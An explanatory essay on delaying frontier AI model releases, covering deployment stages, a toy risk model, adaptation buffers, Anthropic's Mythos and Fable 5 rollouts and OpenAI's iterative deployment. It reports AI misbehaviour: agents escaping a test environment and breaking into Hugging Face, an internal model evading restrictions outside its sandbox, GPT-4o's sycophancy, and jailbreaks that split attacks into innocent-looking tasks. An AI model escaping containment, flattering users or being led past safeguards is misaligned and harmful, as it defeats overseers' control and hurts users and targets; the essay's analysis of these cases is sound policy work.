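# Whether to delay the release of frontier AI models while capabilities grow and society prepares

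## Training, internal use and release as separate decisions

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached so far. A handful of companies build such models, including OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. When one of these companies has a model more capable than any the public can use, it can release the model immediately. It can instead keep the model in-house while governments, firms and security teams prepare, and either continue training better models or slow training too.

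Holding back release while training continues is appealing because it gives society time to prepare and the developer loses little ground. Whether it lowers the risk depends a good deal on what happens inside the company during the wait. That is hard to tell from the word "delay" alone, because a company can hold a model up at any of several stages before public release.

### From pretraining to public release

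Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The developer runs a very large dataset through a neural network that predicts each next piece of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numerical parameters, called weights, to reduce the errors. The resulting model can continue almost any text but does not reliably follow instructions.

Post-training covers everything the developer does to the model after that. The most important part is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes how this training produces models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Developers also use post-training for safety, for instance to make a model refuse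 harmful requests.

A developer may test a model during training, before its own staff use it, and again before outsiders do. Some tests measure capability, such as whether the model can find unknown security flaws, and others measure behaviour, such as whether it stays within its permissions. Outside evaluators take part largely by invitation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) described a system that relies on companies volunteering access and identified short testing windows as one result.

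The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, including for research that leads to the next model. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that this stage often lasts weeks or months. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, for at least six weeks before the company announced it. Internal deployment can also happen in stages. For Astra, OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations (tests of whether a model behaves as its developers intend) that could block internal use. A period of restricted use followed before more employees could use the model as a coding agent.

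Limited release gives access to selected outside organisations, and public release gives it to anyone, or anyone who pays. The interval between them varies a lot. OpenAI's announcement of Astra, quoted in Willison's *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026), promised the model to a limited set of organisations on the first day and to paying ChatGPT users "over the coming days". Mythos went to a small group of partners under Project Glasswing, but the public still did not have it four months after its internal deployment on 24 February 2026.

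That last date comes from the essay *Beware delaying public deployment*, which also supplies the term "internal-public gap" for the difference in capability between the best model a company uses internally and the best one the public can use.

### Which stage waits

Anthropic gave a good illustration of the ambiguity in late 2026, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company was by then running at least four clocks:

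- It had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces.
- It had paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.
- It had postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*.
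- It would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable successors, as Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported.

*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) describes a later start to training, although its headline mentions only the release. Models already on sale stayed on sale. Starting training later also delays the eventual release, but it leaves the company with a weaker model for internal use in the meantime. A company that postpones only the release can use the new model internally while the public waits.

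A longer delay does not necessarily slow AI progress more. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of two of Anthropic's measures. He estimates that the six-week pretraining delay sets back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, given that the company's research continues. The 14-day wait would set back the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI takes over that research.

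The comparison is a little unfair because the wait recurs with every model, while the pretraining delay happens once. Lifland also thinks the projections slightly understate the effect of the pretraining delay. When Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", he was comparing it with the few months that usually separate the leading American companies. Still, in these projections a two-week wait with every model has more effect than a single six-week delay to pretraining. Outsiders also can't easily tell what a company gives up by postponing a stage. A commenter under StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished one round of pretraining and would now use the computing power for post-training, as it might have done anyway.

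OpenAI also made separate decisions about release and training. In September 2026 it held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). That same month, by its own account, it paused training and testing of its most capable models. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's rulebook for dangerous capabilities, a model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the "Critical" level during development needs them at that stage too, whether or not the company plans to release it.

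*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal duties apply mainly when a company releases a system externally, and that companies must disclose little about internal development and use. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a frontier model publicly. A developer that needs more time to meet such a requirement can delay the release while it continues training and internal use. In passages that Lifland quotes, Amodei proposes that the law also cover these earlier stages, with risk assessments at the start of training and of internal deployment and a government power to block either.

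### Three kinds of risk

The stage at which a company waits matters more for some dangers than for others. Misuse is harm that a person does with a model's help, such as the cyberattacks and biological weapons that Amodei gives as examples. Misalignment means that a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, and at worst people lose control of a model capable enough to act against them. Concentration of power is the danger that a few people who control the most capable models use them to dominate everyone else, and the models do exactly as those people ask. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats the extreme forms of misalignment and concentrated power as similar takeovers, except that the first serves a goal no human holds and the second serves the goal of one person or a small group.

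Withholding a model directly reduces misuse by outsiders, who can't misuse it without access, at least until someone steals the weights or a rival releases something similar. But a misaligned model can cause harm inside the company without ever being released. A wide gap between a company's internal models and the public ones also adds to the risk of concentrated power, because it gives insiders an advantage over everyone else. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* says this gap could widen and some important systems may never be released to the public.

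### Capability, preparedness and the size of the step

A simple device makes the effect of waiting easier to follow. Let *C* be the capability of the model a developer releases, and *C*₀ the capability of the last public model. Let *P* be social preparedness: how well governments, firms, defenders and the public can absorb a given capability without serious harm. Deployment risk *R*, the risk that comes from the release itself, is then

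*R* = *f*(*C* − *P*, *C* − *C*₀),

where *f* rises with both terms. The difference *C* − *P* is there because a model that finds security flaws does less damage where firms patch their software quickly. The step *C* − *C*₀ is there because a large jump gives people no intermediate model to learn from.

Suppose the last public model has a capability of 10, the new one has a capability of 12, and society's preparedness is at 9. Capability grows by 1 a month if training continues, and preparedness grows by 0.5 a month. The developer is considering waiting six months.

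| Policy | *C* at release | *P* at release | *C* − *P* | Step | Internal-public gap just after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release at once | 12 | 9 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Stop training, release the frozen model after six months | 12 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Train on, release only the newest model after six months | 18 | 12 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Release every model six months late (first release shown) | 12 | 12 | 0 | 2 | 6 |

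With a frozen model, the arithmetic entirely favors waiting. If preparedness grows at rate *p*, a wait of *T* months narrows the gap *C* − *P* by *pT*, and the step stays the same. Even slow growth in preparedness helps, but if nobody uses the time to prepare, *p* is zero and the wait achieves nothing.

If a developer keeps training while it delays release, capability continues to grow at rate *g*. Over a delay of length *T*, the difference between capability and preparedness, *C* − *P*, changes by (*g* − *p*)*T*, so it narrows only if preparedness grows faster than capability. In the table, preparedness grows half as fast as capability, and a six-month delay doubles the difference from 3 to 6. The step grows by *gT*, from 2 to 8, however fast preparedness grows.

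Because waiting makes the step larger, *p* > *g* is not quite enough for it to lower risk. Suppose risk is a weighted sum, *R* = *a*(*C* − *P*) + *b*(*C* − *C*₀). Waiting then lowers *R* only if *p* > *g*(1 + *b*/*a*), so with equal weights preparedness has to grow more than twice as fast as capability. If preparedness grew by 1.5 a month, it would catch up with capability by the day of release, but the two terms would still add up to 8, compared with 5 for releasing at once. The weights and numbers are invented, but any positive weight on the step increases how fast preparedness must grow for waiting to lower risk.

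A developer can avoid the large step by releasing its models in the order it made them, each after the same delay. Society then has more time to prepare for each model, and the steps between releases stay the same size. The drawback is an internal-public gap that lasts as long as the policy does. With a lag of *L* months the gap is *gL*, which is 6 in the example. If research sped up to 2 a month, the same lag would produce a gap of 12.

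*C* − *P* also keeps growing under a fixed lag if capability outpaces preparedness. In the example, the difference is 0 at the first late release and back to 3 six months later. Without the lag it would be 9 by then, so the public is still better off on this measure. To the public, a fixed lag looks like a series of frozen models. It differs from them in what happens inside the company, which the formula doesn't include.

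### Limits of the device

*C* and *P* share no unit, so a difference of 3 has no meaning on its own, and only the direction of change is informative. Capability has candidate measures. For example, OpenAI has proposed perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, as one basis for common benchmarks, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Preparedness has no comparable scale, and there is probably a different *P* for each danger. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that biological threats are harder to defend against than cyberattacks, but that refusals by the model can reduce the biological risk while hindering defenders less.

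Even *C* depends on the user. OpenAI limited access to Astra's strongest cyber tools, so an approved security team and an ordinary customer do not have the same model in practice. The company conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

That concession bears on a more serious problem, which is that *P* may itself depend on release. If firms and officials learn to cope with a capability mainly by using it, then *p* falls while the developer holds the model back, and even the frozen model loses some of its advantage. Limited release is an attempt to get that learning without the exposure of a public release. OpenAI gave Astra to businesses first so that they could fix vulnerabilities, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). *Beware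 delaying public deployment* guesses that limited release misses most of the benefits of a public one, but offers no measurement to support this.

Finally, the formula assigns no deployment risk to an unreleased model, but such a model can still do harm. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, points out that tests just before release do nothing about a model that misbehaves during training or internal use. One could repair the formula by adding a term that rises with the capability of the best internal model. Continuing to train during the wait would then add to the risk from the first day, and the formula would no longer treat a fixed lag as a series of frozen models.

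### Four positions

Some people would continue training but delay release, so that defenders have time and privileged access to the strongest models before everyone else gets the same capability. Supporters of iterative deployment want developers to release each improved model soon after making it, so that society encounters new capabilities in small steps and learns from each. Critics of the first approach say a developer should delay public access only if it also slows development and internal deployment; *Beware delaying public deployment* makes this argument. Others would slow both training and release, and want developers to show that their safeguards are sufficient before building anything more powerful, as OpenAI proposed in November 2026.

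## The case for training on while holding back release

The case for this policy rests on a prediction that several companies will soon be able to build whatever the leading company has now. If that is right, the leader would give up its lead by stopping its own training, but it wouldn't keep a dangerous capability out of the world. If it instead trains the model and withholds it from the public, a few chosen defenders can use it to look for weaknesses that attackers haven't found yet.

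### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, calls the interval before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". She bases her argument on the cost of training the world's best model, which keeps rising, and the cost of matching any fixed level of performance, which falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip only a couple of years later.

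A government can monitor the frontier by watching a few large companies, but to stop everyone from getting, say, a model that helps a novice attack the power grid, it has to watch more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium, until anyone with a large plot of land comes under scrutiny because of the traces in the soil. She thinks permanent restriction would fail and damage freedom. A temporary restriction is more useful because it gives officials a period when they know what attackers will soon be able to do but attackers can't do it yet.

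Developers can lengthen a buffer by delaying the capability's spread, and forecasters can lengthen it by predicting the capability earlier. Toner supports both and praises companies for running uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task such as making a bioweapon. She thought the buffer for models that help novices create known pathogens had already begun.

A single developer only partly controls how long defenders have to prepare, because a rival may release an equivalent model first. If rivals are five months behind, a developer that waits eight months gives defenders only five months.

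Toner's approach also offers an answer to the worry that capability may outrun preparedness while training continues. Each buffer concerns one fixed capability. If a utility repairs the flaws that one model can find, the repairs still help after an AI company trains a better model. The better model then needs its own buffer, and the answer gets weaker because buffers can overlap. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil. She also says she is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against AI takeover, since people have long experience with others misusing dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than they are.

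Some of the preparation uses the new models, for instance to build better security software before attackers have the same tools, but much of it doesn't. Toner's examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

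*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes in more detail how people adapt. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. By that definition, a delay gives people time to adapt but isn't itself adaptation. The paper sorts measures by the point at which each one interrupts a harm. For example, a criminal might use a model to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its files. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, so that the criminal has fewer people to write to. It can also train staff to recognise the emails, and keep some false documents among the real ones so that whatever the criminal steals is worth less.

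Bernardi and colleagues recommend that companies release frontier systems in stages, to give society more time to prepare. They also suggest giving defenders the strongest systems while everyone else has weaker ones. In cybersecurity, defenders might then find and fix flaws faster than attackers with weaker systems can exploit them. But a delay of a few months helps only if, in that time, someone can identify the risk, choose a response, carry it out and check that it worked. That is probably easier with software patches than with new laws. Society took decades to act against smoking after its harms became widely understood.

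None of this requires the leading developer to keep training. Toner's argument and Bernardi and colleagues' argument are both about who gets access and when. The arguments for continuing to train come mainly from the companies doing it.

### Keeping the choice open

A developer that holds back a model can still release it later, but may be unable to take it back once it is released. This is clearest for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Restricting access to the weights can fail too. Bernardi and colleagues recall that Meta's Llama leaked online a week after Meta made it available to researchers on request. A company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access, but it can't recover what users have already obtained, such as a working attack on a hospital's software.

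Suppose a release gives customers 1 unit of benefit a month, and there is a 10% chance that the model enables an attack that does 60 units of harm. Releasing at once has an expected harm of 6 units. Testing with partners for three months delays the release and loses 3 units of benefit. If the testing would certainly reveal the danger, and the developer could then fix it, waiting is worth it. If the testing would reveal the danger only half the time, waiting prevents 3 units of expected harm, which only equals the benefit lost. The value of waiting therefore depends on whether anyone learns something in that time that would change the decision.

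OpenAI tried a version of this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early language model. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company at first withheld the full model because of the danger of disinformation and spam. It released versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In May it also published sample texts from all four sizes so that researchers could study the models' biases and train people and software to recognise machine-written text.

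When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far, but that outside researchers had shown how extremist groups could adapt the model to produce propaganda. The nine-month staged release may have helped, or GPT-2 may never have been very dangerous. It's hard to tell, because no equivalent model was released all at once for comparison. Still, starting with the weakest version made sense, because OpenAI was publishing the weights and couldn't have withdrawn them.

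### How long Anthropic held back Mythos

Anthropic staged the release of Claude Mythos Preview by choosing who could use it. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, early signs in training suggested it would be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a 24-hour alignment review before wide internal use, to gain some assurance that the model wouldn't damage the company's internal systems. Staff got the first version on 24 February 2026. In testing, they found it could independently discover and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

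Anthropic announced the model in *Project Glasswing* (2026) on 7 April, less than two weeks after Fortune published a story about it, according to SecurityWeek. The company gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. By then, many partners had already been using the model for several weeks.

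Anthropic gave several reasons. It expected similar capabilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not deploy them safely. It argued that defenders needed to start immediately because defending the world's software might take years, while AI could advance substantially in a few months. The skills that make such a model dangerous also make it good at finding flaws for the people who can fix them. Anthropic said it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it wanted eventually to release models of the same class with safeguards it would first test on a less dangerous model. The system card states explicitly that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the counterpart to OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, didn't require any of this.

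In the same documents, Anthropic gave its reasons for continuing to train. It would study Mythos Preview while it developed the next generation of public models and their safeguards. It also argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. If the next model can be released safely and the current one can't, stopping training would only make the public wait longer.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) explained that the company was still withholding such models because no developer had strong enough safeguards. By then Anthropic and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws, far more than had been fixed. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) announced that Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations to the project.

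A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners. Anthropic (2026) called them "two configurations of a new large language model", so neither was Mythos Preview itself. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026), when a user asks Fable 5 about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, the system passes the question to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic suspended both models on 12 June under a government order and restored access on 1 July.

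Sources disagree about the length of the delay because they use different start and end dates. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put it at "less than three months", which fits only if the delay began with the April announcement and ended with Fable 5's launch. Amodei counted from February to June in an October post on X, which the technology blog Tech Trenches quotes. *Beware delaying public deployment* appeared after Fable 5's launch but still described the delay as four months "and counting", because Anthropic had never released Mythos itself to the public.

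| What is counted | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use before the announcement | 24 February | 7 April | 42 days |
| Announcement to first public model of the class | 7 April | 9 June | 63 days |
| Internal use to first public model of the class | 24 February | 9 June | 105 days |
| Internal use to the return of Fable 5 | 24 February | 1 July | 127 days |
| Restriction of the strongest cyber abilities | 24 February | Still in force in October | Over seven months |

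The last row is probably the most relevant to defenders, since the cyber abilities were the main reason for the delay. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that in September, Fable 5.1 was generally available while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners. In October, Anthropic moved the Glasswing members into a larger programme with three tiers of access, which security professionals can apply for.

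The public also received smaller improvements before Fable 5 came out in June, so that release was a smaller jump in capability. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, its best public model was Opus 4.6, and it then released Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Anthropic withheld its strongest model while releasing these improvements, which is a milder policy than releasing nothing until the newest model is ready.

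### The government's restrictions on Fable and GPT-5.6

The suspension of 12 June was a different sort of delay. The US government placed both new models under export controls, which limit foreign access to sensitive technology. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut off everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time.

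Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details of the danger. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. It said the method was essentially to ask Fable to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws, and that other public models could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the finding. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a clear statutory process, but warned that the standard applied to Fable would halt essentially all new releases by frontier developers.

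The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Going by the dates, users were without Fable for 19 days, though Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the suspension two weeks long, and The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* called it roughly three. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, but according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), it remained unclear what technical or policy changes the company had made.

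OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers because the US government had asked it to. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also describes a rollout limited to vetted partners.

These restrictions are weaker examples of an adaptation buffer than Glasswing. A buffer is useful because defenders know what is coming and have time to respond, but they learn very little from an order that doesn't explain the danger. Lawfare criticised the government's approach as arbitrary, with unknown standards. The Fable order covered foreign employees, so it affected some internal use, but *Beware delaying public deployment* notes that it didn't delay development.

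The suspension is also some evidence against the argument from irreversibility. Anthropic withdrew a model it said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It could do this because the model ran on servers the company controlled. The withdrawal didn't undo anything people had done with Fable in its first three days.

### Is the delay a sales technique?

Withholding a model is good publicity. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* sees "elements of a publicity stunt" in Anthropic's announcement, which it compares with OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, although it allows that the caution may be justified. The article argues that a company with the best model has little to lose by creating excitement while it prepares a commercial launch. Tech Trenches, which is harsher, lists Anthropic's 2026 warnings next to the company's product launches and stock-market listing, but concedes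 that it can't prove anyone timed them.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the caution was warranted, though he agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build excitement. He cited people outside Anthropic. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said AI-generated security reports had gone from obviously wrong to real within about a month. Daniel Stenberg of curl, an open-source project, was spending hours a day on such reports. Willison also traced one of Anthropic's examples to a 25 March patch to code about 27 years old in the OpenBSD operating system.

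This is reasonable evidence that the danger was real, but weaker evidence that Mythos in particular had to stay private, because the two maintainers were describing AI-assisted reports in general.

The delay may also have set Anthropic back. In his October post, Amodei wrote that the company probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He isn't a neutral source, and outsiders can't easily check how long the lead was. But a maintainer who fixed a flaw in April benefited from early access regardless of Anthropic's motives.

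Motive matters more for when a delay ends. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed for a general release, and seven days later it released Fable 5. Perhaps these are consistent, since Anthropic had wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and by its own account many users complained that Fable's were too broad. Government and private testers had also spent thousands of hours trying to break them. But Anthropic both set the condition for release and decided when it had been met. A company that does both could end a delay when a rival catches up, whether or not defenders are ready.

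### Can selected partners stand in for society?

The other common objection is that fifty large organisations learn very little on behalf of everyone else. Anthropic's own figures support this. The June expansion added power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, which the company admitted the first group hadn't represented well. Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to the most advanced cyber tools. After the expansion the programme had about 200 members, or one in a thousand of those who need access if the total is only 200,000.

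For software flaws, though, the number of partners is a misleading measure, because when the maintainers of an operating system fix a flaw, they protect everyone who installs the update. Anthropic estimated that for most of the new partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The programme needed to include the organisations whose code everyone relies on, but didn't have to be a representative sample.

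That reply works less well for other dangers. No central piece of code protects people from a persuasive scam, and a bank's security team can't find out how millions of customers will respond to one. Users of the partners' software also have to install the patches, and many won't have seen what the model can do. Limited access can also leak. Tech Trenches reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. So selected partners are a decent substitute for society when a few organisations can fix the problem for everybody, but not when it depends on how ordinary people and institutions behave.

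### Releasing nothing until superintelligence

Safe Superintelligence Inc. took this policy to its extreme. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said they would release nothing before their only planned product, a safe superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything). They argued that having no products to ship would keep short-term commercial pressure from interfering with safety work.

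This plan loses most of the advantages of the moderate version. Defenders get no early access, because there are no partners. Institutions can't prepare for a known threat, because nobody outside sees the intermediate models. The developer keeps its choice open for as long as possible, but learns almost nothing from outsiders that would help it choose. Society then has to go from whatever other companies have released to superintelligence in one step. The remaining benefit is freedom from commercial pressure, which matters if that pressure is what makes developers careless.

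Sutskever later partly moved away from the plan. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he still saw merit in staying out of day-to-day competition. But he said the company might change course if superintelligence turned out to be far off, or because there is value in people seeing powerful AI at work in the world. He now put more weight on deploying AI incrementally and in advance, because people find it very hard to imagine such systems until they see them. He thought that even a company that went straight for superintelligence would release it gradually, and that the open question was what to release first.

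## The case for releasing early and in small steps

Sutskever's second thoughts are close to what OpenAI, his former company, has argued for years. Under its policy of iterative deployment, OpenAI releases models promptly, watches how people use them and applies the lessons to the next one. Supporters think that withholding a model to give society time to prepare also deprives society of much of the experience it would use to prepare.

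### OpenAI's doctrine from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI made the case for early, gradual release in *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, three months after the launch of ChatGPT. The company defined AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI is better than a sudden one because people can learn what the systems do, adapt the economy and write regulations while the stakes are still fairly low. It wanted to avoid situations where society has only "one shot to get it right". It also thought that planning without real systems to study was very difficult, since most expert predictions about AI had been wrong.

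The 2023 version had conditions. OpenAI expected to become more cautious as its systems approached AGI. It promised to change its plans significantly if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted, and it suggested that developers might one day need independent review before they started training.

OpenAI made the case more strongly in early 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It argued that if capability grows continuously, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and so "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". If AI is instead going to jump suddenly from solving toy problems to changing the world, developers can only rehearse for that moment and treat today's systems with exaggerated caution, which is how OpenAI now explained its handling of GPT-2. OpenAI still allowed that it might restrict a dangerous model to trusted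 users, or release tools the model had developed without releasing the model itself.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disputed the company's account of its history, saying that the staged release of GPT-2 was already iterative deployment, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. He also thought the post made the company more inclined to release models unless someone had incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, Fortune (2025) reported.

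In July 2026, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Altman called the incident the "biggest single redirection" in the company's safeguards and policy, according to Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Because the model had not been released, a policy about when to release models could not have prevented the break-in.

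In September Altman wrote that the industry's older safety frameworks had focused on deploying finished models, and that attention now had to shift to development. OpenAI had begun writing safety cases (structured arguments that it is safe enough to proceed) before large reinforcement learning runs, as Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reported. Altman told the UN Security Council that developers shouldn't train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

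OpenAI kept releasing models after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. The next day, it launched an upgraded version of a less advanced model and a set of always-on agents, according to CityNews' *Altman unveils ‘always-on’ AI agent after OpenAI shelves model over safety concerns* (2026). In a CNBC interview, as summarised in Greek by reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*, Altman said the shelved model had done slightly worse on some safety evaluations and that the decision leaned towards excess caution.

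Sam Altman most recently defended releasing AI early and in small steps on 18 November. He described the summer's incidents as lessons and said that contact with reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), which relays a New York Times report. Twelve days later, he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they did not say where the first limit should be or who would check compliance.

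OpenAI's view of release changed little in 2026, but the company no longer thinks that learning from the current model is enough to justify training the next one. It had allowed for roughly this change in 2023. In the interview that Mint summarised, Altman also spoke of faster improvement between successive models. Faster improvement makes it harder to release in small steps, because each release then becomes a larger step.

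### Faults that testing misses

Release exposes a model to far more situations than any test can. Suppose a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations. A developer that tests 10,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A million conversations with selected customers would produce about ten cases and almost certainly reveal the fault, while a public release with a hundred million conversations would produce about a thousand. Each case affects someone, so starting with selected customers lets the developer find the fault while exposing far fewer people to it.

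For faults that turn up at random, a limited release is nearly as informative as a public one and much safer. It is less informative when a fault depends on who the user is. For example, corporate security teams rarely ask a chatbot whether to leave their husbands, so a release limited to them may miss faults that appear in such conversations.

OpenAI discovered a fault of this kind in GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. An update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them excessively. According to the company's post-mortem, published the following week, automated evaluations had generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version in comparison tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests that decided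 the launch measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the favourable results.

Users noticed the model's sycophancy within days. They posted conversations in which it praised absurd business ideas and congratulated someone who said they had stopped taking medication. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April. It began restoring the previous version the next day and finished about 24 hours later, about four days after completing the release. The company then promised to test for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

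This is a success for learning from release, but a smaller one than it looks, because human testers had sensed a problem before the launch and OpenAI overruled them. It's also hard to establish what harm the update did before OpenAI withdrew it. OpenAI admitted that the update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive acts. Critics have accused GPT-4o of worsening serious mental-health problems in some users, according to Το Βήμα's *Ο Sam Altman σπεύδει να διορθώσει την κατεύθυνση της OpenAI* (2025), a Greek version of a Wall Street Journal report. Those accusations cover a much longer period than the update's four days, so withdrawing it didn't settle them.

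The same report traces the flattery partly to OpenAI's decision to train on one-click feedback from users, which had also greatly increased daily use of ChatGPT. Το Βήμα reported that in December 2025, as Google gained ground, Altman told staff to make better use of users' signals, believing the company had dealt with the worst effects. OpenAI had learned from release that flattery can hurt people, but also that the training that produced it brought users back more often. Iterative deployment gives a company evidence about both safety and sales, but doesn't determine which will influence the next model.

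Monitoring a released model can also expose deliberate misuse. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it had detected in mid-September and attributed, with high confidence, to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. They split the operation into innocent-looking tasks and told the model it was working for a legitimate security firm. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, with people making a few decisions per target.

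Anthropic investigated for about ten days, closed the accounts as it found them and notified the affected organisations. If the attackers had downloaded an open-weight model, no developer would have seen the traffic. In its report, Anthropic also warned other defenders about a method that no test had predicted in such detail, although some security researchers complained that the report lacked the technical indicators they would need to look for the same attackers. The case is good evidence that monitoring works. It is weaker evidence that release makes people safer overall, because the group couldn't have used the tool for these intrusions if Anthropic hadn't released it.

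OpenAI's most direct evidence that use reveals missed faults comes from a model it was using internally, before any release. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work on its own for very long periods. Staff saw it get around restrictions on what it could do outside its test environment, behaviour that none of the existing evaluations had captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and built a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions, since each action could look acceptable by itself. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be of low severity.

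OpenAI concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment", but it did so only in the sense that the company extended access gradually. A developer that withheld every model from the public could have learned the same lessons from its own staff. In November OpenAI also brought in researchers from four outside organisations, including METR, to assess its models and safeguards, according to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Such assessments don't require a public release either.

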